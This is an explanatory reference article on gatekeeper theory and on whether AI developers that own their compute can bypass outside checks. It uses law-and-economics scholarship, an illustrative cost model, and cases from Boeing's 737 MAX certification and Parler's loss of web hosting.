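# Whether vertically integrated AI developers can route around would-be gatekeepers

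## What is a gatekeeper, and what must be true for one to work?

Companies that develop the largest AI models need computing power ("compute") on a scale that few organisations can supply. Some rent all of it from a cloud company. Others own the chips and data centres and employ the staff who run them.

Suppose two developers each set out to train a model that a safety law forbids. One rents computing from a cloud company, and the other runs its own data centre. If the cloud company finds out and closes the first developer's account, training stops until the developer finds another supplier that has enough free chips and is still willing to serve it. No outside firm can stop the second developer by closing an account. One of the engineers who run its data centre may object, resign or call a newspaper, but they all answer to the same managers who ordered the training.

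In the first case the cloud company acted as a gatekeeper, an outside party that can prevent misconduct by withholding cooperation the wrongdoer needs. The idea comes from the law of corporate fraud, where the gatekeeper is typically an accountant, a lawyer or an investment bank. It carries over to AI fairly easily, because most developers buy a great deal from other firms. Vertical integration, in which one firm owns successive stages of production that it could otherwise buy from others, threatens gatekeeping. Google, which designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, has gone a long way in that direction. Whether such a firm still needs any outsider who could and would refuse to cooperate is a question of fact, and the older legal theory is a good guide to which facts matter.

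### Refusing and reporting

Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the idea of a gatekeeper its standard form. He asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly benefit from it, but who might be able to stop it. His examples ranged from accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients to employers who hire immigrants without papers. Some of these people are private parties "able to disrupt misconduct" by withholding their cooperation, and he called their liability gatekeeper liability. He had already addressed the problem in a 1984 *Yale Law Journal* article on corporate liability, and Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, treats the two articles together as the seminal ones. Corporate lawyers now use the idea routinely. Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman (2009), in *Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement*, list gatekeeper control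 alongside public agencies and private actors as a mechanism of enforcement.

Regulators look for a gatekeeper where direct enforcement against the wrongdoer is difficult, as *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) explains. Threatening the accountant as well as the fraudster is practical because the fraudster may expect to escape, or may have spent the money by the time anyone sues, while the accountant is easier to find and has a licence and a career to protect. Gatekeepers also usually gain nothing from the misconduct itself, which *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) treats as central to the approach. A moderate penalty can therefore outweigh the fee an accountant earns by ignoring the fraud, whereas only a very large one would outweigh what the client stands to make. An accountant who refuses to take part in time also prevents the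 fraud.

The word "gatekeeper" has other uses that are easily confused with this one. Laidlaw traces "gatekeeping" to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who in 1947 applied it to the wife or mother who decides which foods reach the dinner table. Media scholars later used it for editors who choose which stories to run. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Google's parent company is a gatekeeper because other businesses have to go through Google to reach their customers. Kraakman's sense concerns whether Google itself has to go through anyone else.

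Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, complains that legal scholars have been unclear about which gate the gatekeeper keeps and who stands on either side of it. In his reading of Kraakman, the gate is the certification a company needs to carry out its wrongdoing. For an AI developer, the gate could also be a shipment of chips or a connection to the electricity grid, provided that the project cannot continue without it.

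Unlike a gatekeeper, a whistleblower cannot block misconduct by withholding approval. In Cunningham's account, a gatekeeper who fails to get a false statement corrected resigns or refuses to sign, and can do so without telling anyone why. A whistleblower tells the authorities or the public, and the misconduct continues until someone with power over the wrongdoer acts on the information. One person can hold both roles. American auditors can refuse to sign a company's accounts, and since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act they must also report illegal acts to the securities regulator if the company does not deal with them satisfactorily.

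Scholars draw the line between gatekeepers and whistleblowers in slightly different places. Zittrain, summarising Kraakman, lists whistleblowing as one of several roles a gatekeeper can take on, while Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, cites Kraakman for the contrast between the two. The stricter usage, which separates them, is more helpful for AI because much of the outside scrutiny of AI developers consists of testing and publishing. An evaluator who finds that a model can help build a weapon has no veto if the developer is free to ignore the report. Barnett, in *Intermediaries Revisited*, similarly distinguishes certifiers who only vouch for a product's quality from those who can also keep it off the market.

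Kraakman also distinguished two ways of refusing, the bouncer's and the chaperone's. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns away parties who fail some simple test. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with the client, and watches and influences what the client does. Zittrain illustrates the difference with two American defamation cases about online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe as a mere distributor of what its users uploaded, believing (wrongly, Zittrain says) that the company could not screen the material beforehand. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the heavier duties of a publisher, because the company had promised a family-friendly service and did remove objectionable posts. A publisher has a chaperone's duty, since it has to read the posts and judge whether they are true. A service that only has to delete a post after the injured person complains is closer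 to a bouncer.

A chip seller that checks each buyer's name against a sanctions list is a bouncer. The check costs little, but it catches only buyers on the list. An evaluator who spent months inside a developer's offices and could insist on changes before a release would be a chaperone. The evaluator could catch far subtler problems, but only at much greater expense and with the developer's help.

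### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman did not think that gatekeeping was always worth the trouble. He set four conditions, which Zittrain quotes from the 1986 article.

The first condition for a gatekeeper to work is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. If a fine or a prison sentence would deter the wrongdoer, it is simpler to threaten the wrongdoer directly than to rely on a gatekeeper. Penalties fail to deter when the offender is hard to catch or when the harm is larger than anything the offender could pay for. The usual worry about AI is that a developer whose model caused a catastrophe could owe more than it owns, and bankruptcy limits what any court can take from it.

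The next condition is that the gatekeeper has too little private incentive to refuse. If an investment bank already turns away dubious companies to protect its reputation, a legal duty to do so would add cost for little gain.

There must also be gatekeepers who can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". This means an outsider must be able and willing to stop the project, and must keep refusing however much the client wants approval. The client must be unable to get the same thing elsewhere.

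Finally, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Partnoy gives the example of Aurora Foods, a food company whose managers allegedly disabled their auditors' accounting software and kept a second set of books. He thinks any gatekeeper would have had to spend a great deal to uncover that. Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties, since a lawyer or banker who has to treat each client as a suspect becomes less useful to honest clients.

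The third condition is the one in question for AI developers that own their supply chain, but it caused problems long before AI. Van Loo describes a 2012 order in which the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign the report that Facebook had to file every two years. The order did not stop Facebook from responding to a refusal by switching auditors, so the auditor risked losing a client if it refused. Technology can also create new ways around a gatekeeper. In a 1985 article that Partnoy cites, Donald Langevoort suggested that technology might give companies so many ways to raise money that investment banks would no longer be gatekeepers.

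Facebook at least still needed an auditor of some kind. US law likewise requires a listed company to have an outside certified accountant sign off its annual report, however many accountants it employs. No comparable barrier stops a developer from hosting its own training runs, so the "market alternatives" in Kraakman's condition include the developer's own departments. The developer can internalise the function by replacing an outside supplier or reviewer with a unit of its own. After that, a refusal from outside can stop the project only if working around it costs more than the project is worth.

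### Why an outsider would refuse

Later writers mostly focused on the words "and will". John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, defined the gatekeeper as a "reputational intermediary", someone who pledges a professional reputation to investors to back what a company tells them. Partnoy gave the example of a security worth $25. A gatekeeper that certifies it at $50 may gain higher fees or future business, but loses later if investors discover the truth and stop trusting its certifications. As long as the later loss is larger, the gatekeeper should be honest even with no threat of a lawsuit. Partnoy doubted that the loss is always larger. He also found it odd that so many scholars trusted reputation to discipline gatekeepers but not the companies selling the securities.

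The later scandals at Enron and WorldCom supported the doubters. Fox's *Gatekeeper Failures* treats them as the background to Coffee's 2006 book on gatekeepers. The explanations Cunningham collects include the small number of large audit firms, the gap between an individual partner's financial interests and the firm's, and the growth of other services that auditors sold to the companies they audited. The strategy's well-known flaws, according to Tuch's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), include gatekeepers' financial dependence on their clients and their tendency to care more about escaping liability than about preventing the wrong.

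Liability was supposed to make up for weak reputations, but it also raises the price of the gatekeeper's service. Assaf Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) addresses this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one client in a hundred is a fraud, that the gatekeeper cannot tell which one, and that each fraud would cost the gatekeeper ten million dollars in damages. The gatekeeper has to add about a hundred thousand dollars to every client's fee, and honest clients pay nearly all of the total. Some of them will drop the service. Zittrain cites an earlier article in which Hamdani similarly argued that strict liability for online gatekeepers would deter too much. A large AI developer can also respond to a higher fee by doing the work in-house, so a penalty meant to make an outside gatekeeper stricter can also hasten its replacement.

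Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, preferred fixing the market for certification to imposing gatekeeping duties by law. He modelled certifiers who stand between producers and buyers and decide how much to spend on accurate screening. In his account, contracts alone should often give certifiers enough reason to screen well. Where buyers cannot tell careful certifiers from careless ones, he would have lawmakers publish certifiers' past records so that the careless ones earn lower prices. Where certifiers might cheat, he proposed letting each choose its own screening standard and accept penalties for falling short. This approach depends on buyers caring about the certificate, and it leaves open what happens when a producer can sell without one.

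### From chip design to finance

Several kinds of outsider contribute to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time.

The process starts with chip design. Training requires AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A developer without its own design buys from a chip designer. The designer licenses specialised software, and sometimes ready-made pieces of circuitry, from other firms.

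Most chip designers send their finished layouts to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For advanced AI chips, that is mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC's suppliers include the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines print the finest patterns onto silicon. A handful of other firms make the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

Tens of thousands of these chips go into a data centre, along with cooling, networking that lets them work as one machine, and an electricity supply that may match a city's. The outsider here may be a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run data centres at the largest scale, or a smaller compute provider. A developer that builds its own data centre still deals with landowners, construction firms, electricity utilities, makers of turbines and transformers, and the local authorities that issue permits.

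Next, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, after each batch. It then trains the model further on answers that people or automatic checks have graded. Training can take months, and if the compute is rented, the provider is involved throughout. Other outsiders supply the training material. Publishers license their archives, and contractors recruit people to write and grade answers.

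Testers check AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user. They do this before release and, increasingly, during training. Developers have their own teams for this work. External evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, do the same kind of testing from outside the developer.

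A finished model reaches users through the developer's own website and programming interface, Apple's and Google's app stores, or the catalogue of a cloud company that resells it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, usually on a third-party hosting site. Business customers who build the model into their own products are also outsiders at this stage.

Finance comes last in this order only because it is involved in every other stage. Developers have to pay for chips and buildings long before the model earns anything. The money can come from venture investors, lenders, public shareholders, or the profits of the developer's other businesses, and insurers may take on some of the risk.

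## How does owning the supply chain remove a gatekeeper's power?

When one of these outsiders refuses to cooperate, the developer has three ways to carry on. It can do without whatever the outsider supplied, perhaps by training a smaller model on chips it already has. It can switch to another supplier. Or it can bring production in-house, either by building the thing itself or by buying a company that already makes it.

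A developer that owns its data centres has already spent the money and time needed to build them, so it loses nothing when a cloud company refuses to serve it.

Gilson (1990), in *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*, made a similar point about lawyers. Professional rules forbid them to bring lawsuits whose only purpose is to burden an opponent with costs. Gilson argued that clients as a group would choose such a rule, because none of them knows in advance which side they will be on. Once a dispute starts, a client may want to bring such a lawsuit, and the lawyer can act as a gatekeeper by refusing to file it. But this works only while clients tolerate it. Gilson wrote that the threat to the system comes "from the demand side, not the supply side". Lawyers may lose their power without becoming less principled, once clients get better at judging and choosing them.

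### Why firms make what they could buy

Most firms that integrate have no gatekeeper to escape from. Economists explain the choice between making and buying by comparing what each costs to organise, an approach that goes back to *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937). Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production, and answered that using the market has its own costs. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. A long-term contract saves some of this work, but nobody can foresee exactly what the buyer will need years later, so the contract sets limits and lets the buyer fill in the details as needs arise. The buyer then directs the supplier much as an employer directs a worker.

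In Coase's account, a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making the same exchange on the open market. Growth eventually stops because managers who oversee more activities manage some of them badly.

Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, added a prediction about which purchases firms bring in-house. He distinguished generic assets, which many customers can use, from specific ones, which lose value if moved to another use or user. Ordinary buying and selling works well for generic goods. With specific assets, a buyer may start with many bidders, but once one of them has invested for that buyer alone, the two depend on each other. If something unexpected happens and a lot of money is at stake, either side may then exploit that dependence. The remedy is a long contract that binds both sides or, in the extreme case, a single owner for both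 stages of production.

Compute can be standard or specialized. Many customers want standard Nvidia GPUs, but a campus that a cloud company lays out for one developer's training runs is harder to rent to anyone else. A developer that has written its software around one type of chip also cannot switch quickly to another.

Economists call the exploitation of such dependence "hold-up". *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains it with a printing press that a publisher rents for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs its owner $1,500 a day, and the remaining $4,000 just covers the investment. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the press is installed, the publisher can claim it is short of money and push the rent down to a little over $3,500, because that is still the owner's best offer. The owner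 then loses almost $2,000 a day to the publisher. The owner can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper loses a lot of money if it misses a day's printing, so the owner can allege a breakdown or high maintenance costs and ask for more.

According to Klein and colleagues, this may be why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. Book publishers can wait to print, and they can use a press anywhere in the country. Magazines fall in between and tend to use long contracts. An AI developer racing to release a model before its rivals is more like a newspaper, because a supplier could hurt it badly by delaying it a few months.

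Economists disagree about how often hold-up explains integration. The standard example is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. *The holdup game* (2020) recounts that Coase considered and dismissed this explanation because he thought contracts could generally deal with the threat. He argued that if hold-up did motivate General Motors, the case was an exception. Klein replied that this view of contracting was too simple.

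Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents computing from cloud companies that sell competing models. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it warned investors that those companies might favour their own products in pricing or in access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A developer worried about this has reason to want its own data centres even if it intends to obey every safety rule.

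A supplier can stop a dangerous project only if the developer depends on it, but that dependence also lets the supplier raise its price or favour its own models. A developer that owns its supply chain to protect itself from this also removes a potential gatekeeper, whether or not it meant to.

### How a refusal changes inside the firm

Ownership also changes who settles a disagreement. Klein and colleagues point out that when a machine is poorly maintained, a user who rents it has to prove a breach of contract, which is slow and expensive, while a user who owns it can fire the employee responsible. Williamson argues more generally that courts enforce contracts between firms, but a firm is "its own final court of ultimate appeal" in disputes between its departments. So if a manager at a developer's own data centre objects to a training run, the developer settles the dispute itself.

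A developer that owns its machines still depends on the people who understand them. Klein and colleagues note that an employee with special knowledge of a machine can still cheat its owner. If only a few engineers can keep a large cluster running, their threat to walk out may be more powerful than a cloud company's threat to close an account. However, they work for the developer, which can train or hire replacements.

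Integration has drawbacks, or one firm would end up making everything. Williamson argues that a large firm cannot simply buy its suppliers and step in only when that helps, because it cannot credibly promise to leave them alone the rest of the time. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profits between divisions, so the acquired supplier's managers have less reason to work hard. They may also spend more time on office politics. Even a very rich developer therefore has reasons to keep buying much of what it uses from outside suppliers, any of which might refuse to sell.

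### The cost of avoidance

A simple model shows when such a refusal matters. It is this reference's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. For each way past a refusal, take the cash it costs and add the months of delay multiplied by what a month is worth to the developer. The lowest total is the cost of avoidance:

C = min (cash cost + months of delay × value of a month)

The refusal stops the project only if C exceeds G, the developer's gain from going ahead unchanged. G is measured against the developer's best alternative, which may be to drop the project or to change it to satisfy the gatekeeper. The cash cost includes any loss from doing without something, such as the lower earnings of a weaker model.

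Let G be $10 billion and let a month be worth $1 billion. Now consider four developers.

The single-cloud developer rents everything from one company, which refuses to supply the project. Each month of delay costs $1 billion. Moving to another cloud would cost $2 billion and take nine months, because the software needs rewriting and the other suppliers have few spare chips, for a total of $11 billion. Redesigning the project to need far less compute would cost $2 billion and take ten months, for a total of $12 billion. Building a data centre would cost $15 billion and take two years, for a total of $39 billion. Even the cheapest option costs more than the project is worth, so the refusal stops the project.

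The three-cloud developer owns no more than the single-cloud one, but it already runs its software on three clouds. When one provider refuses, the developer moves the work to the other two. The move costs $1 billion, and the project goes ahead a month late.

A developer that owns its compute does not notice the refusal, because it was not buying anything from the cloud company.

The last developer also owns its compute, but the law forbids it to release the model without the signature of one particular outside body, so its own staff cannot sign instead. It could release the model anyway and face an expected penalty of $12 billion, or withdraw from the country and lose $15 billion of business, but either would cost more than the project would bring in.

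| Developer | Cheapest way past | Cash cost | Delay | Cost of avoidance | Does refusal stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cloud | Switch supplier | $2bn | 9 months | $11bn | Yes |
| Three clouds | Move work to the other two | $1bn | 1 month | $2bn | No |
| Owns its compute | Carry on | $0 | None | $0 | No |
| Needs a legal signature | Release without it and face the penalty | $12bn | None | $12bn | Yes |

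The developer that uses three clouds can get around a gatekeeper even though it owns no data centres. Kraakman's condition about "market alternatives" already covers this case, but it is easy to miss if we consider only who owns the data centres. Ownership makes no difference to the developer that needs a signature. If it sold its data centres and rented the same machines back, getting around the missing signature would still cost $12 billion.

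The three-cloud developer is still more exposed than the owner. If all three cloud companies refuse together, perhaps because the same law binds them, redesigning the project would cost it about $12 billion, so it stops the project. The owner still pays nothing. A gatekeeper too weak to stop a project may still be able to get it changed. Suppose the cloud company will cooperate if the developer spends one more month on safety tests. Going ahead without the tests is then worth only $1 billion more than running them. The three-cloud developer would have to spend $2 billion to avoid the tests, so it runs them, while the owner can skip them for free.

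The legal signature has weaknesses too. If the expected penalty is cut to $4 billion, the developer releases the model without the signature. If the law accepts a signature from any of twenty private firms, the developer can keep asking firms until one agrees, which puts it in much the same position as the three-cloud developer.

If a month is worth half a billion dollars, the single-cloud developer can switch for $6.5 billion and the refusal no longer stops it, but switching costs $20 billion if a month is worth $2 billion. A race between developers makes each month worth more, so it makes a supplier's refusal more costly, although it may also raise the gain from pressing on.

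These are all costs on the day of the refusal, and a developer that expects trouble can lower them beforehand. Klein and colleagues point out that a publisher that fears hold-up may keep standby presses that would otherwise not be worth having. An AI developer could similarly reserve some capacity with a second cloud company and keep its software ready to run there.

Anthropic's own customers faced a similar problem in the summer of 2026. According to Jan Karstens, a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Anthropic received an order to keep foreign nationals off its top models and could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Teams that had assumed any supplier could disappear overnight "barely noticed", he said, while the others had to scramble.

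### Having the power and not using it

A gatekeeper that could stop a project may still prefer to let it go ahead. In the model, the gatekeeper refuses only if the penalty it expects for cooperating, plus the damage to its reputation, exceeds the fees and investment value it would lose by refusing.

If helping with a forbidden project carries a one-in-ten risk of a $10 billion fine, the cloud company that supplies the single-cloud developer faces an expected penalty of $1 billion. If the expected damage to its reputation is another $1 billion, it would lose $2 billion by helping. Refusing would lose it only the $1 billion of profit from the developer's one-year contract, so it refuses.

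If the contract instead runs for ten years at the same yearly profit, refusing would cost the cloud company about $10 billion, so it cooperates. It also cooperates under the one-year contract if it owns shares in the developer that would lose $5 billion in value after a refusal. The single-cloud developer would still have to spend $11 billion to get around a refusal, so the cloud company has the same power as before, but using it would be too expensive.

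A gatekeeper loses less by refusing a customer when another is waiting. If the owner of the printing press turned the publisher away, he would lose $2,000 a day rather than $5,500, because somebody else would pay $3,500. A cloud company can refuse one developer and rent the machines to another, provided that chips are scarce and the machines suit other customers. Scarcity also makes it harder for the rejected developer to find a replacement. If there were a glut of chips, a refusal would do less to stop the developer, and the cloud company would be less willing to refuse.

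A gatekeeper can also reduce its expected penalty without refusing anyone, by limiting what it learns about its clients. Cunningham notes that auditors have long resisted any duty to look for fraud, and lawyers have resisted investigating companies before share offerings. He says gatekeepers fear that showing they can do a task will make them liable for failing at it. A cloud company may have the same reason not to learn what its customers are training.

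*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) describes how the largest cloud companies rent computing to AI developers, invest in them, sell their models and compete with them. Amazon and Google do all four with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If either company refused to serve Anthropic, it could therefore lose rental income, commission on sales and the value of its Anthropic shares. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that those shares carry no votes, so the two companies have little formal say in what Anthropic does.

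Anthropic has also promised to pay its main cloud suppliers large sums "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. Williamson's theory predicts this kind of commitment, because it protects a supplier that has to build capacity before the customer uses it. It also gives the supplier years of guaranteed income, which it would put at risk by refusing to supply Anthropic.

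In a competition study that Amazon and Microsoft supported, Meyers and Bourreau found limited evidence that the big cloud companies had unduly constrained the choices of the developers they fund. This is good news for competition, but less reassuring for anyone hoping that cloud companies will stop a dangerous project. If they seldom use their influence for profit, that may be because conflict with a large customer is expensive, and it would be just as expensive if the purpose were safety.

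### Would duties on suppliers make developers build sooner?

Suppose a law makes cloud companies check what their customers are training and refuse forbidden projects. One objection is that the law would defeat itself by driving more developers to build their own data centres.

Coase described the mechanism in 1937. A sales tax falls on a purchase from another firm, but not on the same work done in-house. Quotas and price controls can have the same effect if they exempt firms that produce for their own use. He wrote that all such rules encourage firms to grow. *The New Gatekeepers* similarly suggests that duties to police other companies "may even reshape business organizations". Still, Coase found it hard to believe that such measures had brought firms into existence. He thought firms existed mainly because using the market has a cost.

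The sums involved in AI suggest that he would be right here too. Reuters reported that Anthropic's long-term computing commitments had passed $400 billion by early 2026. If a duty to check customers raised prices by one per cent, which is only a guess, it would add about $4 billion over the life of those contracts. A developer that builds for itself saves the supplier's profit margin, which is probably much more than one per cent, and no longer has to fear hold-up by its cloud company. A developer that has not built for those reasons is unlikely to do so to avoid a small surcharge.

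Developers already accept larger charges when they get something in return. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales made through their marketplaces in 2025. Those sales made up 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue that year and 48 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro. The comparison is imperfect because a marketplace, unlike a safety check, brings in customers. Even so, a charge many times the guessed cost of the duty did not make Anthropic sell less through its cloud partners.

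Few developers could afford to respond by building their own infrastructure. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. Companies with that much money could build much of their own, but a small developer with a few hundred million dollars will have to rent for as long as it trains large models. Even a rich developer would have to wait, because a large data centre needs land, permits and a power connection before any chips are installed, which commonly takes years. Until the data centre opens, the developer still depends on its cloud supplier.

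The objection is stronger if it rests on the risk of refusal, because the fee for checking customers is a minor part of what a developer might lose. If the single-cloud developer sees a one-in-ten chance that its supplier will block the $10 billion project, its expected loss is $1 billion. That justifies some precaution, but the developer is unlikely to spend $15 billion on a data centre for this purpose alone when it could keep some capacity ready with a second cloud company. A duty on one supplier is therefore more likely to make developers spread their business across suppliers than build their own data centres. If the duty binds every cloud company, spreading no longer helps, and building becomes more attractive to a rich developer that expects repeated refusals, which may be the kind of developer the law is most concerned about.

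The objection is also stronger for services that are cheap to bring in-house. A team of safety testers needs salaries, computing time and access to the model, but not heavy infrastructure such as a power station. If new liabilities led external evaluators to charge more or object more often, a developer that didn't have to use them could rely on its own staff within months.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by placing the same duty on anyone who runs a large training job, whether in a rented data centre or their own. In Coase's example, a sales tax makes firms larger only because work done in-house is not taxed.

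## What happened when others built or bought their way past a gatekeeper?

Three cases from outside AI show what it takes to get past a gatekeeper. Boeing's own employees took over much of the checking that a government agency used to do. Two social networks, Parler and Gab, lost their web hosts and got back online in different ways. Russia assembled a fleet of oil tankers that could sail without Western insurance.

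### Boeing and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has to approve an airliner several times before it carries passengers. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) explains that a type certificate approves the design and a production certificate approves the manufacturing. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Boeing cannot get these certificates from anyone else, so it resembles the developer in the cost-of-avoidance model that needs a legal signature. The model therefore implies that the FAA should be a strong gatekeeper.

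However, the law lets the FAA delegate the work behind the signature to people at the companies it regulates. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, describes how this delegation changed. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, some employed by manufacturers and some independent, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which took full effect in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorised whole companies, and experienced ones could choose and manage the employees who acted for the agency. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these representatives, and their questions to the FAA generally went through Boeing managers and advisers.

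The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself. For the 737 MAX, the latest version of a 1960s aircraft, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, about two dozen of them engineers. Boeing had more than thirty representatives for each person in that office.

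The items that the FAA first kept and later handed over included safety documents for new software called MCAS. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The pilots could not recover, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

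The House committee found four occasions on which Boeing's representatives knew something important and did not pass it on to the FAA:

- In 2013, one of them agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training.
- In 2016, another questioned whether MCAS could activate repeatedly, after a test pilot had trouble with it. Boeing concluded that this broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments.
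- Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In 2017, one knew that an alert for disagreement between the sensors did not work on most of the fleet.

Some of these people had raised their concerns inside Boeing, but they often had no specific duty to tell the FAA and had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the older one, people expected to lose their livelihoods if they failed to judge as the FAA would. He thought that this check had gone.

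Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing disputed the account of the 2013 meeting, saying its staff had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same record gave a different description to use with outsiders.

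A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) reached a similar view of the scheme. It found that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The ODA structure also did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

Delegation was only part of the problem. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period in which manufacturers did much of their own certification. In 2018, four of them approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. FAA managers could also give way to Boeing without the ODA scheme. The House committee describes them overruling the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favour on rudder cables and lightning protection. Staff of the Senate Commerce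 Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions even while the agency was recertifying the MAX. An outside reviewer may therefore be no stricter than an inside one, but delegation did cut the FAA off from the people who knew most about the aircraft.

Congress had been pushing for more delegation, and in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, it passed a law requiring the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual, with some exceptions. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* of December 2020 removed that duty, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. It also banned undue pressure on company employees who act for the FAA. The agency must now approve those employees directly and appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with them, according to AVweb's *Congress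 Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*.

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2020) also requires manufacturers to run a confidential system for employees to report hazards, and to send the FAA a summary of the reports at least twice a year. The law gave an expert panel the right to enter manufacturers' premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. After the panel's review, the FAA may limit, suspend or end a company's authorisation. The law authorised $27 million a year for three years to hire and keep specialists, but it left delegation in place.

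The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. It returned part of this power on 29 September 2025, as Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026) reports. Boeing and the FAA then issued the certificates in alternating weeks, according to Funk's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (2026). From 20 July 2026, Boeing could again issue them for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

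The weekly turns gave the FAA a rare chance to compare an inside inspector with an outside one, and FAA (2026) reports that the two made comparable findings over eight months. This is encouraging, but Boeing knew the agency was comparing them. The test also covered the last check on a finished aircraft, whereas the trouble with MCAS began when Boeing and the FAA approved the design.

Having the FAA issue certificates itself did not make production safe either. In January 2024, when only the agency could issue certificates for the 737 MAX, a panel blew out of a nearly new one in flight. Later that year, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) described those processes as "not effective". Control over certificates does little to ensure safety if the agency does not know what happens earlier on the production line.

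Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Boeing lost billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA, which followed three days after the second crash. Despite its influence at home, Boeing still needed approval abroad, because an airliner that cannot land in Europe or China is hard to sell.

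The comparison with AI fails in several places. Boeing's representatives used authority delegated by the FAA, which could withdraw it. A developer that tests its own models usually doesn't rely on delegated authority, so a regulator has less to withdraw. Aviation also has detailed standards and a long record of accidents for judging an inspector's work, while the tests for dangerous behaviour in AI are much newer. Finally, a regulator can ground every aircraft of a type, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

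### Parler and Gab

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, rented its servers from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon closed Parler's account. Amazon said Parler had repeatedly failed to remove posts promoting violence despite warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parler back online after getting boot from Amazon over riot* (2021). Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores.

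Parler had no other host ready. The New York Times (2021) reported that many large hosting companies turned it down before SkySilk, a small provider near Los Angeles, took it on. Parler relied on a Russian company and a Seattle company for other services. Snopes' *Is Parler Being Supported by a Russian Company?* (2021) found that a limited version of the site had appeared by 20 January with the Russian company's technical support. The network itself did not return until 15 February, after just over a month offline. SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021) reported that users could not see their older posts when it came back.

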